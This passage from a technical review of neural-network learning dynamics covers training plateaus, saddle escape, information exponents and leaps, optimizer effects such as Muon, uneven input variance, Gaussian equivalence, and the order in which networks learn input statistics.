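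Rawal and DeWeese also explain why the student does not escape from zero separately for each of the teacher's features. When its weights are near zero, the student is almost linear and responds only to the average of the label times the input, ⟨τξ⟩. With a single output, this average is one vector, to which every feature contributes a term. If the teacher has perpendicular vectors B₁ and B₂ with output weights β₁ and β₂, and the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the student grows along β₁B₁ + β₂B₂. Its overlaps with the two features rise together in the ratio β₁ to β₂. In simulations with three features, the course of one overlap predicted the other two.

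The terms can also cancel. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two features so that they increasingly opposed each other, Γ fell and the escape time rose in proportion to 1/Γ. If Γ is zero, their law no longer applies, and any escape depends on higher-order terms. With several outputs, the correlation is a matrix that can have several strengths, and linear networks can then learn in stages.

For the teacher with two equal sigmoidal units, the common direction is B₁ + B₂. The best linear prediction along this direction removes 3/π, or 95.5 percent, of the initial error. This accounts for nearly all of the 96.5 percent that the student removes before the symmetric plateau. The theory of the first escape does not cover the later specialization.

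### The effect of the optimizer

Plateaus also depend on the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD's noise has little effect on the order of the stages. Corlouer and colleagues trained a six-layer linear network on a target with five singular values. Both full gradient descent and SGD learned the singular values from largest to smallest, but SGD took longer to learn each one.

Natural gradient descent nearly removed the plateau in Inoue, Park and Okada's committee machine. In *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari attribute the plateaus of such networks to singular regions of weight space, where some changes in the weights have no first-order effect on the output. Natural gradient descent compensates for this by rescaling the training steps.

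Muon, a recent optimizer used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, also evens out the steps. It treats each weight matrix's update as a set of directions with different strengths and makes all the nonzero strengths approximately equal. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Muon is fast because it avoids the saddles that gradient descent passes. Their theory covers Spectral GD, a simplified version without momentum.

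In a two-layer linear network, Spectral GD increases the weights of both layers at a constant rate in every direction. Their product grows as t², so a direction of strength c is fully learned after a time proportional to √c. A direction of strength 0.25 therefore takes half as long as one of strength 1. Gradient descent learns the stronger direction first, and its escape time is about a quarter of the weaker direction's. In linear attention, gradient descent learns the heads one by one, whereas Spectral GD learns them all at once.

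Avoiding the saddles can hurt generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues built a network with seven types of input and seven types of output, each with its own encoding of the same simple task. They trained it on 14 of the 49 input-output combinations. SGD and Spectral GD both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network also solved the other 35. It had found a shared solution of rank four, the dimension of the task, whereas the Spectral GD network had memorized the training combinations separately.

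Learning in stages is not always better. In another experiment, each image contained a digit and a single lit pixel whose position also gave the answer. SGD learned to recognize the digit better than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright.

Muon should also shorten a symmetric plateau, at least when each step averages over many examples, because it would enlarge the weak gradient that separates the units near the symmetric point. A smooth loss curve under Muon is therefore weak evidence that a network has no saddles, since the same network might stall under gradient descent.

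## How the target's structure sets the escape time

In the committee machine, the student finds the common direction of the teacher vectors almost at once because a sigmoidal unit has a strong linear part. If the target has no linear part, finding a direction can take most of the training run. Two numbers, the information exponent and the leap, describe how long this search takes.

A single-index target, τ = f(B·ξ), depends on the input only through one hidden direction B. A multi-index target depends on several inner products, yₙ = Bₙ·ξ, but far fewer than the input dimension N. The committee machine's teacher is a multi-index target with one direction per hidden unit.

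### The search for one direction

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied a student with a single unit whose activation is the target's own function f. They rescale its weight vector J to length one after every step, so the overlap m = J·B describes the student's progress completely. For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the average of (σ − τ)² is

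2 Σₗ uₗ² (1 − mˡ),

where uₗ is the coefficient of degree l in the Hermite expansion of f, with every polynomial scaled to variance one. The information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero whose coefficient is not zero. It is one for ReLU and the usual sigmoid, and two for x² and |x|. For the third Hermite polynomial, He₃(x) = x³ − 3x, it is three. Small changes to the function can matter a great deal: x³ on its own equals He₃(x) + 3x, so its exponent is one.

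A random J has an overlap of about 1/√N with B. When m is this small, the term of degree k dominates, and the slope of the error is proportional to m^(k−1). With learning rate η and α examples per input dimension, the overlap therefore follows

dm/dα = ηc m^(k−1),

where c is a constant. Solving this equation from m = 1/√N until m is of order one gives three cases:

- k = 1: the overlap grows at a constant rate, and ηα is about 1/c.
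- k = 2: the overlap grows exponentially, and ηα is about log(N)/(2c).
- k ≥ 3: the overlap grows faster as it gets larger, and ηα is about N^((k−2)/2)/((k − 2)c).

The learning rate η is limited because individual examples also push m at random. Over αN examples, these pushes add up to about η√(α/N). Their total stays below the starting overlap of 1/√N only if η is at most about 1/√α. For k ≥ 3, setting η to this limit gives α ≈ N^(k−2), or N^(k−1) examples in total.

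Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD needs about N examples for k = 1, N log N for k = 2 and N^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, and that a few additional factors of log N are enough to guarantee success. For k ≥ 2, SGD uses almost all the examples during the search. Once the overlap has reached any fixed value, SGD can finish training with a number of examples proportional to N.

With 1,000 inputs, a random start has an overlap of about 0.032. A linear target (He₁) then needs on the order of 1,000 examples, and He₃ needs on the order of 1,000,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The slower growth of the overlap accounts for a factor of 32 in this difference, and the smaller learning rate for another 32. According to the equation, the improvement for He₃ looks sudden because the overlap takes about 70 percent of the total time to climb from 0.032 to 0.1, and at that point the error has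 fallen by only 0.1 percent.

In simulations of He₃ with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples per run. Almost all of them went into the search, and its length varied between runs. When the overlap started at 0.5, 1.5 million examples were enough. All of these runs started with a positive overlap. If the overlap starts negative, He₃'s gradient pushes the student back toward zero overlap, where the gradient vanishes.

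Adding units or layers does not remove the obstacle. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves that ordinary SGD without weight rescaling needs at least about N^max(k−1, 1) examples. The result covers two-layer networks with very many units, and deep networks whose first layer is much narrower than the input and whose gradients are well behaved. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a small learning rate and a correlation loss, which rewards outputs that vary together with the labels.

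The exponent applies to the number of examples, so a training curve plotted against steps can look quite different. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues showed that averaging each step over a batch of up to about N^(k/2) examples reduces the number of steps in the search without changing the total number of examples. For He₃ with 1,000 inputs, a batch of 32,000 would let the search use its million examples in about 32 steps.

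### Finding a direction and differentiating units

The search plateau and the symmetric plateau both end when a small overlap has grown large, but they differ in what the student has yet to learn. On the search plateau, the student has almost no overlap with the hidden direction, and the loss is still near its starting value. This plateau can occur with a single unit, so permutation symmetry cannot be its cause. On the symmetric plateau, the units have already aligned with a shared direction and removed most of the error, but they have not yet specialized to different teacher units.

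This suggests that the angles between units could distinguish a search from a symmetric plateau in networks without a known teacher. Units that start in independent random directions should still be nearly perpendicular to each other during a search, but nearly parallel on a symmetric plateau.

The length of the plateau, measured in training examples, is less conclusive. A search for a third-degree direction (k = 3) can explain a length that grows as N², but the committee machine's symmetric plateau cannot. Growth of about N log N is consistent with both a search with k = 2 and the symmetric plateau.

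*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that two gradient steps on the same large batch are enough to find He₃'s direction, while specialization in committee machines remains hard. He₄ also remains hard, even though it has only one direction, because it is symmetric under a change of sign. Whether reusing data helps therefore depends on whether the target has such symmetries.

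### Several directions and the leap

When the target depends on several hidden directions, the student can use those it has already found to find the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how much this helps with a quantity called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of the hidden variables yₙ and add these products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any product adds, in the order that makes this number as small as possible. For Gaussian inputs, a new variable that enters through a Hermite polynomial of degree three counts three times, so He₃(y₁) has a leap of three, equal to its information exponent.

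| Target | Cost of each product | Leap | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ + y₁y₂ + y₁y₂y₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | N |
| y₁y₂y₃ | 3 | 3 | N² |
| y₁y₂y₃ + y₁y₂y₃y₄y₅y₆ | 3, 3 | 3 | N² |
| y₁y₂y₃y₄y₅y₆ | 6 | 6 | N⁵ |

The first target is called a staircase. Let Rₙ be a unit's overlap with the nth direction. The term y₁ moves R₁ at a rate that does not depend on N. Once R₁ is large, y₁y₂ moves R₂ at a rate proportional to R₁, and then y₁y₂y₃ moves R₃ at a rate proportional to R₁R₂, so each step starts with a strong gradient. If the target is y₁y₂y₃ alone, the student has to find all three directions at once, because each overlap moves at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, which is about 1/N at the start.

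A more complicated target can therefore be easier to learn. Adding y₁y₂y₃ to the product of six variables lowers the number of examples needed from about N⁵ to about N². For 100 inputs, that is a drop from roughly ten billion examples to ten thousand.

Targets with several large leaps produce a sequence of plateaus and drops. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 300 units and 100 inputs of +1 or −1 on a sum of four products. The products contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so the leaps (the number of new inputs in each product) were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the first product after roughly N steps, the next two after about N³ steps each and the last after about N⁴. Five-layer networks behaved similarly on other targets, and their plateaus stood out more as the input dimension grew.

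They conjecture that SGD needs time of about N^max(leap, 2) for almost all choices of the products' coefficients. The exponent is one higher than in the table because it measures computing time. Each step uses one example, but calculating the gradient for one unit takes about N operations. A leap of three would therefore take about N² examples and N³ operations, which is consistent with the N² examples that Ben Arous and colleagues found for He₃. The exponent is at least two because even the easiest targets need about N examples.

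Abbe and colleagues proved only part of this. They showed that a two-layer network learns single products and certain nested sums, such as y₁y₂ + y₁y₂y₃y₄, within the predicted number of examples. Their proof requires each hidden variable to be a single input component. It also modifies ordinary SGD by training the first layer before the second, limiting the size of the weights, and starting the output weights so small that the units hardly affect one another. The proof therefore covers units that learn independently, but not the interaction that makes the committee machine's units align with different teacher units.

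The evidence that SGD cannot do better is also incomplete. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for inputs of ±1, algorithms that learn only from noisy correlations need a number of queries proportional to N^leap, but SGD is not such an algorithm. Barzilai and Shamir's bound does apply to SGD, but it depends on the information exponent, so it limits only the first search. For y₁ + y₂y₃y₄y₅, the information exponent is one, so the bound does not rule out a quick escape from the later plateau, where the leap is four.

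### The committee machine as a leap of two

Symmetric targets can be harder to learn than their leap would indicate. The target y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₁y₂y₃ has a leap of one because each variable appears alone in one of the first three terms. Swapping any two variables leaves the target unchanged, so a student whose initialization treats all three alike first learns only their sum. Abbe and colleagues note that SGD needs many more steps to distinguish the three.

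For Gaussian inputs, they propose to rotate the hidden directions and use the largest leap that any rotation gives. Take y₁ + y₂ + y₁y₂, and let u₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and u₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2. The target becomes

√2 u₁ + ½(u₁² − u₂²).

The variable u₂ appears only as a square, so the leap is two, although it was one in the original coordinates.

The same rotation applies to the committee machine with two teacher units. Its target, g(y₁) + g(y₂), does not change when y₁ and y₂ are swapped, so it contains only even powers of u₂. With sigmoidal units, the lowest term that involves u₂ is proportional to u₁(u₂² − 1). The student first finds u₁, the shared direction, and then needs a leap of two to find u₂, the difference between the teacher units. A leap of two takes about N log N examples, which matches the length of the symmetric plateau.

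In this case, differentiating the units and finding the missing direction are the same event. The leap correctly gives how the plateau's length depends on N, but not how it depends on other factors. When the teacher and student widen together, the plateau gets longer even though the leap stays at two. Zhou and colleagues find that a different exponent sets the specialization time for networks whose width grows in proportion to N.

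### How far the exponents predict real training

Calculating either exponent requires knowing the target function and the input distribution, which are both unknown for real tasks. The standard results also assume that inputs vary equally in every direction. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025) shows that an effective dimension replaces N when Gaussian inputs have unequal variances. Correlations between the hidden variables can also lower the exponent.

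A random start is also close to the worst case, since it contains almost no information about the target. For He₃ with 1,000 inputs, raising the starting overlap from 0.032 to 0.1 makes the initial gradient ten times as strong. A network that has already learned related tasks may start with a larger overlap, and the exponent would then overestimate the length of its plateau.

Another weakness of the exponents is that they depend only on which coefficients are zero, not on the size of the others. Barzilai and Shamir point out that most functions have an information exponent of one or two, but this does not show that long searches are rare, because a tiny linear part lowers the exponent to one without helping much. With 1,000 inputs, a linear coefficient below about 5 percent of the cubic one contributes less to the initial gradient than the cubic part does. In an extreme case, the target sin(√N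 B·ξ) has an exponent of one but an exponentially small linear coefficient, and Barzilai and Shamir proved that SGD on two-layer networks makes almost no progress on it in any number of steps polynomial in N. For predicting a plateau in a network of realistic size, the sizes of the coefficients probably matter more than the exponent.

The escape time also depends on the algorithm. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis (2025) found that in certain cases a larger learning rate makes a smaller exponent apply. This exponent is the lowest degree that remains after the most helpful transformation of the labels. Reusing examples can have the same effect.

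Tests on real data are scarce. The closest may be in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025), which studies FastICA, a standard algorithm that learns without labels by looking for the direction in which data are least Gaussian. On artificial data with an information exponent of four, FastICA needs about N⁴ examples for N inputs. On patches of ImageNet photographs, it made no progress with 2N examples, as the theory predicts, but succeeded with 2N². The theory correctly predicted a search phase but greatly overestimated its length, since N² is a million times smaller than N⁴ for 1,000 inputs. Skewed pixel statistics cannot explain the difference, because FastICA's usual measures of non-Gaussianity ignore skewness. Ricci and colleagues suggest that images are much less Gaussian than their artificial data.

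The available evidence for language models concerns the order in which they learn tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that 54 of 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than the simpler tasks they combine. A staircase would produce this order, but so would any process in which harder tasks take longer to learn. To test the leap, researchers would have to remove a simpler task from the training data and measure how much longer the composite task takes to learn.

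## Inputs with uneven variance

Researchers in the 1990s often saw plateaus when they trained small networks. Plateaus are rare in ordinary training today, although hidden units have the same symmetry as before. Yoshida and Okada (2019), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, therefore looked for the cause in the data. When they trained a small ReLU network on IRIS, a dataset with four measurements per flower, the loss stalled partway. A similar network trained on the 784-pixel digits of MNIST showed no obvious plateau. The contrast remained when they kept the inputs but replaced the labels with the outputs of a teacher with two sigmoidal units, so the inputs alone can cause this difference.

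The standard theory misses this because it assumes the inputs have the same variance in every direction. Real inputs are correlated. Neighbouring pixels of an image tend to be bright or dark together, so a few directions in input space account for most of the variance. The covariance matrix C records these correlations, and its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions.

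### Overlaps weighted by the covariance

If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance C, the inner products xᵢ and yₙ are still jointly Gaussian, but their covariance is now JᵢᵀCBₙ instead of Jᵢ·Bₙ. A training step moves Jᵢ along the input ξ, so JᵢᵀCBₙ changes in proportion to ξᵀCBₙ. Averaging over ξ brings in another factor of C, and the rate of change depends on JᵢᵀC²Bₙ. The rate of change of that quantity depends on JᵢᵀC³Bₙ, and so on. Yoshida and Okada therefore defined a series of weighted overlaps,

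Rᵢₙ⁽ᵉ⁾ = JᵢᵀCᵉBₙ, Qᵢₖ⁽ᵉ⁾ = JᵢᵀCᵉJₖ, Tₙₘ⁽ᵉ⁾ = BₙᵀCᵉBₘ.

The series ends because C satisfies a polynomial equation. If C has two distinct eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, then C² = (λ₁ + λ₂)C − λ₁λ₂I, where I is the identity matrix, so the second-order overlaps can be computed from those of order zero and one. With L distinct eigenvalues, the theory needs L copies of each changing overlap. For two student and two teacher units, the original seven numbers become 14 with two eigenvalues and 5,488 with 784.

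The equations depend on C only through its eigenvalues, unless the teacher vectors align more with some eigenvectors than with others. Random teacher vectors do not, provided that many eigenvectors share each eigenvalue.

### Small inputs give long, low plateaus

Yoshida and Okada first gave all directions the same variance μ. As μ fell, the plateau became longer and its error lower. Its length grew faster than 1/μ, the factor by which a linear network slows down. For two sigmoidal units and a small learning rate, linearizing the equations at the symmetric point gives the time constant of the escape:

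1/λ = π √((2 + μ)(2 + 3μ)³) / (4ημ³).

When the variance μ is small, the escape time is about π/(ημ³), so halving the variance makes the escape take eight times as long. The sigmoidal function is almost linear for small inputs, and a linear student can match the teacher by learning only the sum of the teacher vectors. The units separate because of the cubic part of the activation, which shrinks much faster than the linear part as the inputs get smaller.

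The mean eigenvalue is about 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST. The table shows what the theory would predict if each dataset's variance equaled its mean eigenvalue in every direction.

| Variance μ | Time constant of the escape | Plateau error as a share of the starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9 | 0.29/η | 20% |
| 1 | 15.2/η | 3.5% |
| 0.112 | 2,900/η | 0.13% |

This supports Yoshida and Okada's own caveat that MNIST may have a plateau too long and too low to notice. A run could end on that plateau, and the loss curve would look as if training had converged.

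However, the two values exaggerate the contrast. They match the average squared input, which depends on the inputs' means as well as their variances, while the theory assumes means of zero. The actual variances average about 1.1 for IRIS and 0.07 for MNIST, a ratio of 17 rather than 142. IRIS also has only four inputs, which is far from the thermodynamic limit.

Comparing networks of different widths can reveal a hidden plateau. If a wide network stalls because its units are alike, its error should match that of a network with one hidden unit. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Mézard and colleagues trained sigmoidal networks of several widths to tell odd from even MNIST digits. All of them first reached roughly the error of the single-unit network, and the wider ones improved on it only later. The same happened on the image datasets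 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

MNIST training therefore does have a plateau, but this comparison does not show what causes it. Both layers started with weights of about 0.001, and such small weights can also make a wide network behave like a narrow one.

### Uneven spectra shorten the plateau

Yoshida and Okada then kept the mean eigenvalue at one but gave half the directions a higher variance and the other half a lower one. As they widened the gap between the two variances, the plateau became shorter.

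*Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2025) derives a formula that explains this. For a typical random teacher and a fixed mean eigenvalue, the time constant of the escape is inversely proportional to the mean squared eigenvalue. Eigenvalues of 0.3 and 1.7 have a mean square of 1.49, which reduces the time constant from 15.2/η to 10.2/η. Two equally common eigenvalues can at most halve the time constant.

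Real data are much more uneven. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrices often follow a power law, in which the l-th largest is proportional to 1/l^(1+β). Worschech and Rosenow used L distinct eigenvalues that follow this law, each shared by the same number of directions. With their mean fixed at one, their mean square grows in proportion to L. For β = 1, escape from the plateau should be 2.1 times faster with four distinct eigenvalues than with one, 6.9 times faster with 16 and 26 times faster with 64. In their simulations with 1,024 inputs, the plateau shrank as L increased and eventually disappeared.

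For large networks with M units in both student and teacher, the escape time is proportional to M²/(ηL). One factor of M comes from Worschech and Rosenow's choice to divide the learning rate η by the number of student units. Without this division, the escape time is proportional to M, as it is for inputs with equal variance.

Uneven variance also weakens the argument that infinite input dimension is a mild assumption. If L grows in proportion to N, a few directions dominate the weighted overlaps and chance differences between teachers do not average out, so the length and height of the plateau vary from run to run even in the thermodynamic limit.

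After the escape, uneven variance slows learning. The student learns each direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so after α examples per input dimension, the directions with eigenvalues well below 1/(ηα) are still mostly unlearned. Together, these directions make the error fall as α^(−β/(1+β)) instead of exponentially, until the student has learned even the weakest ones. For β = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples. For CIFAR-5m, a large set of images similar to CIFAR-10, Worschech and Rosenow estimated β at about 0.3, which means halving the error takes about 20 times as many examples. They found the same power law in simulations with ReLU units and with students wider than their teachers.

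A power-law spectrum thus makes specialization look less abrupt because it shortens the stall and stretches out the improvement that follows. This probably explains much of Yoshida and Okada's puzzle. It also means a smooth loss curve on natural images does not rule out specialization.

Uneven variance changes the search for a single direction in a similar way. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, studied the target (B·ξ)², which has an information exponent of two, using inputs whose i-th covariance eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^a. The covariance-weighted overlap still grew exponentially from its small starting value, and faster for larger a, but then approached its final value slowly. For a = 2, their bound on the time needed to come within ε of that value grows as 1/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the approach is exponential when the variances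 are equal.

They also tracked the average squared difference between the student's weights and the target's. It barely changed until the loss had almost converged, because the loss depends mainly on the high-variance directions while this measure counts all directions equally. The same run can therefore show a plateau in the weight difference even after the loss has dropped.

### High variance along the target direction

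So far the teacher has been random, but in practice the directions in which the inputs vary most are often good predictors of the label. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest case in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*. They used a spiked covariance, where the variance is 1 + κ along one direction θ and 1 along all others, up to an overall scale. The target depends on a single direction B.

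A spike along B can keep a student from aligning with B instead of helping it. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues studied a ReLU unit whose weight vector is kept at length one, trained on a target with an information exponent above two. For spikes of moderate size, the unit's overlap with B almost always stays at about 1/√N forever, even with unlimited data. Turning toward the spike increases the variance of the unit's output. At small overlaps this output hardly correlates with the label, so the extra variance only adds error, and the gradient pushes the weights away from B.

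Dividing the unit's inner product by its standard deviation, much as batch normalization does, removes this obstacle. If the spike is strong and well aligned with B, it then raises the starting overlap, measured with the covariance, from about 1/√N to √(κ/N). With 1,000 inputs and κ = 32, the overlap rises from 0.032 to 0.18.

The number of examples saved depends on the target and the algorithm. For training on a fixed dataset with equal variances, the known guarantee requires about Nᵏ examples when the information exponent k is three or more, which is N times the number for one-pass SGD. With k = 5 and a well-aligned spike of size √N, the guarantee improves from N⁵ to N⁴, or to N³ if each gradient is also multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. With k = 3, the spike helps only when combined with this correction, which lowers the requirement from N³ to N². The spike does not help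 if κ is smaller than 1/(B·θ).

With two teacher units, specialization requires variance along the difference between the teacher vectors. Worschech and Rosenow's formula for this case contains the factor (B₁ − B₂)ᵀC²(B₁ − B₂), and the escape rate is proportional to this factor when the other terms stay fixed. Extra variance along B₁ − B₂ therefore shortens the symmetric plateau. Variance along the sum of the vectors helps the student find the shared direction but does not contribute to the factor.

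### When non-Gaussian inputs obey the Gaussian equations

All these results assume Gaussian inputs, and pixels are not Gaussian. However, the equations only require the inner products xᵢ and yₙ to be jointly Gaussian. This property is called Gaussian equivalence, and it means that a Gaussian model with the same means and covariances predicts the same error.

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues used this property to solve the hidden manifold model, in which inputs come from a low-dimensional source. Estimates that MNIST images vary along about 14 dimensions and CIFAR-10 images along about 35 motivated the model. To generate an input, the model draws D independent Gaussian numbers, mixes them with a matrix F into N correlated numbers u, and applies a function f to each of the N numbers. If f returns only the sign, every component of the input is +1 or −1. The teacher computes the label from the D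 original numbers, which the student never receives.

Each of the student's inner products is a sum of N weakly dependent terms, so a version of the central limit theorem applies. The function f affects these sums only through the averages ⟨f(u)⟩, ⟨u f(u)⟩ and ⟨f(u)²⟩, where u is a standard Gaussian variable. When f is the sign function, each input acts like 0.80u plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.36.

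Student units still specialize in this model. With 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden dimensions and two units in each network, they began to do so after about 10N examples. The equations closely matched a single run, in which both layers were trained from small initial weights. A numerical search also found the familiar saddle, where the student performs no better than a single unit.

In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) proved that Gaussian equivalence holds under certain conditions when one layer generates the inputs, and conjectured that it also holds for deep generators. They tested the conjecture on images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, and the equations again agreed very well with a run of SGD. But the labels came from a random teacher, so the test shows only that the Gaussian equations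 can hold for image-like inputs, not whether they still hold when the label is what the image depicts.

The equivalence can fail in several ways:

- **The student's weights align too closely with the generator.** The terms in the sum then no longer average out. If f has an even part, as ReLU does, the weights must also avoid the direction in which all inputs have equal weight.
- **The source has too few dimensions.** The theory assumes that D grows in proportion to N. In simulations with D between 25 and 200, final errors deviated from the predictions, mostly because random teacher vectors are not exactly perpendicular under the covariance weighting. The estimate of 14 dimensions for MNIST is smaller still.
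- **The inputs form clusters.** *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) cites work in which a single Gaussian with the right covariance predicts the wrong error. This happens if the clusters have different covariances or the teacher vector correlates with the data.

The equivalence can also hold early in training and fail later. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports an experiment with a single unit in which the Gaussian equations predicted the test error correctly up to a training time of about 10. They then became inaccurate because the unit had begun to use properties of the inputs that means and covariances do not capture.

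## Learning from higher-order input statistics

Images and text have many statistical properties beyond their means and covariances. Networks trained on them tend to learn the means first, then the covariances and then more complicated statistics. Even a single hidden unit can learn in this order, so the data can produce stages in training that do not depend on symmetry among units.

### Cumulants

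The first cumulant of a distribution is its mean, and the second is its covariance. Each higher-order cumulant measures the correlation among three or more variables that the lower orders do not explain. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third onward are zero.

For example, take two fair coin flips, x₁ and x₂, each worth +1 or −1, and let x₃ = x₁x₂. Each variable has mean zero and each pair is uncorrelated, as for three independent flips. But the product x₁x₂x₃ is always 1, whereas for independent flips it averages zero. The average of this product is the third-order cumulant of the three variables.

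A single variable also has higher-order cumulants. If its mean is zero, the fourth is ⟨x⁴⟩ − 3⟨x²⟩². This is 0 for a Gaussian with variance one and −2 for a fair coin flip with values ±1, which has the same variance.

Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, used this difference to build two classes of inputs with the same mean and covariance. The first class is Gaussian noise with variance one in every direction. The second is the same except along one hidden direction, where each input is a mixture of a coin flip and Gaussian noise, scaled to variance one. Because the means and covariances match, a linear network cannot separate the classes, and a Gaussian theory predicts that no network can.

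With unlimited computing power, about N examples are enough to detect the difference, where N is the number of inputs. Under a widely used conjecture, a broad class of efficient algorithms needs about N². In simulations, two-layer networks learned the task with about N² examples, while networks with a fixed random first layer did no better than guessing. For 1,000 inputs, this leaves a range from roughly a thousand to a million examples in which the difference is detectable in principle but not by these algorithms.

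### Evidence from images

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt conjectured that neural network classifiers use input statistics of increasingly high order as they train, which they called the distributional simplicity bias. To test this, they trained ResNet18, a deep convolutional network, on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and on three artificial versions of the dataset, starting from the same weights each time. They then evaluated all four networks on real photographs.

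| Artificial training images | What they preserve of CIFAR-10 | Steps with the same accuracy as real training images |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from one generative network per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m, from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, the network learned from real photographs only what it could have learned from Gaussian noise with the same means and covariances. Higher-order statistics matter later in training, and removing them from the training images lowered the final accuracy of various deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

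Networks can learn in this order without small random starting weights. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet started with large, strongly correlated weights and still learned CIFAR-10 in the same order, only faster. Random starting weights were a possible cause because sums of many randomly weighted inputs look Gaussian.

The artificial datasets do not separate the cumulant orders as cleanly as the table suggests. The Gaussian is the only distribution with a finite number of nonzero cumulants beyond the mean, so a dataset cannot have a nonzero third cumulant and zeros at every higher order. The generative networks change many orders at once. The higher cumulants of their images probably also differ from those of real photographs, yet the accuracies stayed close for hundreds of steps. Refinetti and colleagues inferred that networks use only part of each cumulant at that stage.

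In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training. This shows more directly what a network relies on.

In one test, researchers edited CIFAR-10 images of one class as little as possible so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class. A network that ignored these statistics would still recognize the original class and would pick the new one less than 10 percent of the time, the rate of random guessing. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of convolutional network classified over 40 percent of the edited images as the new class.

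In another test, the artificial images kept only the low-order statistics of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked first on images that matched only the class means, then later and higher on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified images made of independent random pixels better than real images. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below chance. The networks had therefore stopped relying on the simple statistics, at least in the form that these images preserve. The decline was small on handwritten digits, where means and covariances alone produce recognizable images.

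### Evidence from text

In text, the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens and so on are the counterparts of low-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues proved that if two collections of text have the same frequencies for groups of up to k tokens, the vectors representing them in a language model have the same moments up to order k.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, on random text that matched the frequencies of single tokens or of neighboring pairs in real text. The loss on this text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256 of training, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, where a model uses the earlier part of a passage to predict the rest. In the largest model, the loss on pair-based text became lower for later tokens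 in a passage than for earlier ones only after step 8,000, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested higher-order interactions among tokens. They trained simplified transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact at once: up to three with two layers, nine with four layers and 33 with six layers. They used these models to rewrite passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then trained a standard transformer on the original stories and tested it on the rewritten passages during training.

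The standard transformer learned to fill in missing words. Its loss stalled until about step 5,000 and then dropped quickly, equally on all versions of the text until about step 6,000. The loss on the three-token version barely changed after step 10,000, the loss on the nine-token version leveled off around step 30,000, and the loss on the 33-token version was still falling at step 100,000. The abrupt drop therefore came while the network was learning low-order interactions, and it learned the higher-order ones gradually afterward. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next word, learned the interactions in the same sequence but without a visible plateau.

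Plateaus did separate the learning of different interaction orders in an artificial task where tokens interact only in groups of four. A simplified three-layer transformer first stalled at the lowest loss possible with pairwise interactions, then at the lowest loss possible with three-token interactions. The last layer's weights started to change first, followed by the middle layer's and then the first layer's.

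Rende and colleagues showed why learning in the first layer is delayed in a two-layer version with simplified inputs. If the first layer's weights are zero, they receive no gradient. With Gaussian data and a slight penalty on large weights, zero is a stable state, but correlations among three tokens can make it unstable. The first layer therefore starts near a saddle caused by small weights. The layers are not interchangeable, so permutation symmetry among them cannot explain this sequence. The analysis does not predict how long each stage lasts, and the rewritten texts may retain traces of the originals.

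### How correlated hidden variables shorten a plateau

Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, explain both the plateaus in artificial tasks and their absence in much real training. Their task, the mixed cumulant model, is to distinguish Gaussian noise from inputs with three hidden signals:

- a shifted mean along a direction m;
- extra variance along a direction u, produced by a Gaussian hidden variable p;
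- a non-Gaussian distribution with variance one along a direction v, produced by a coin flip q.

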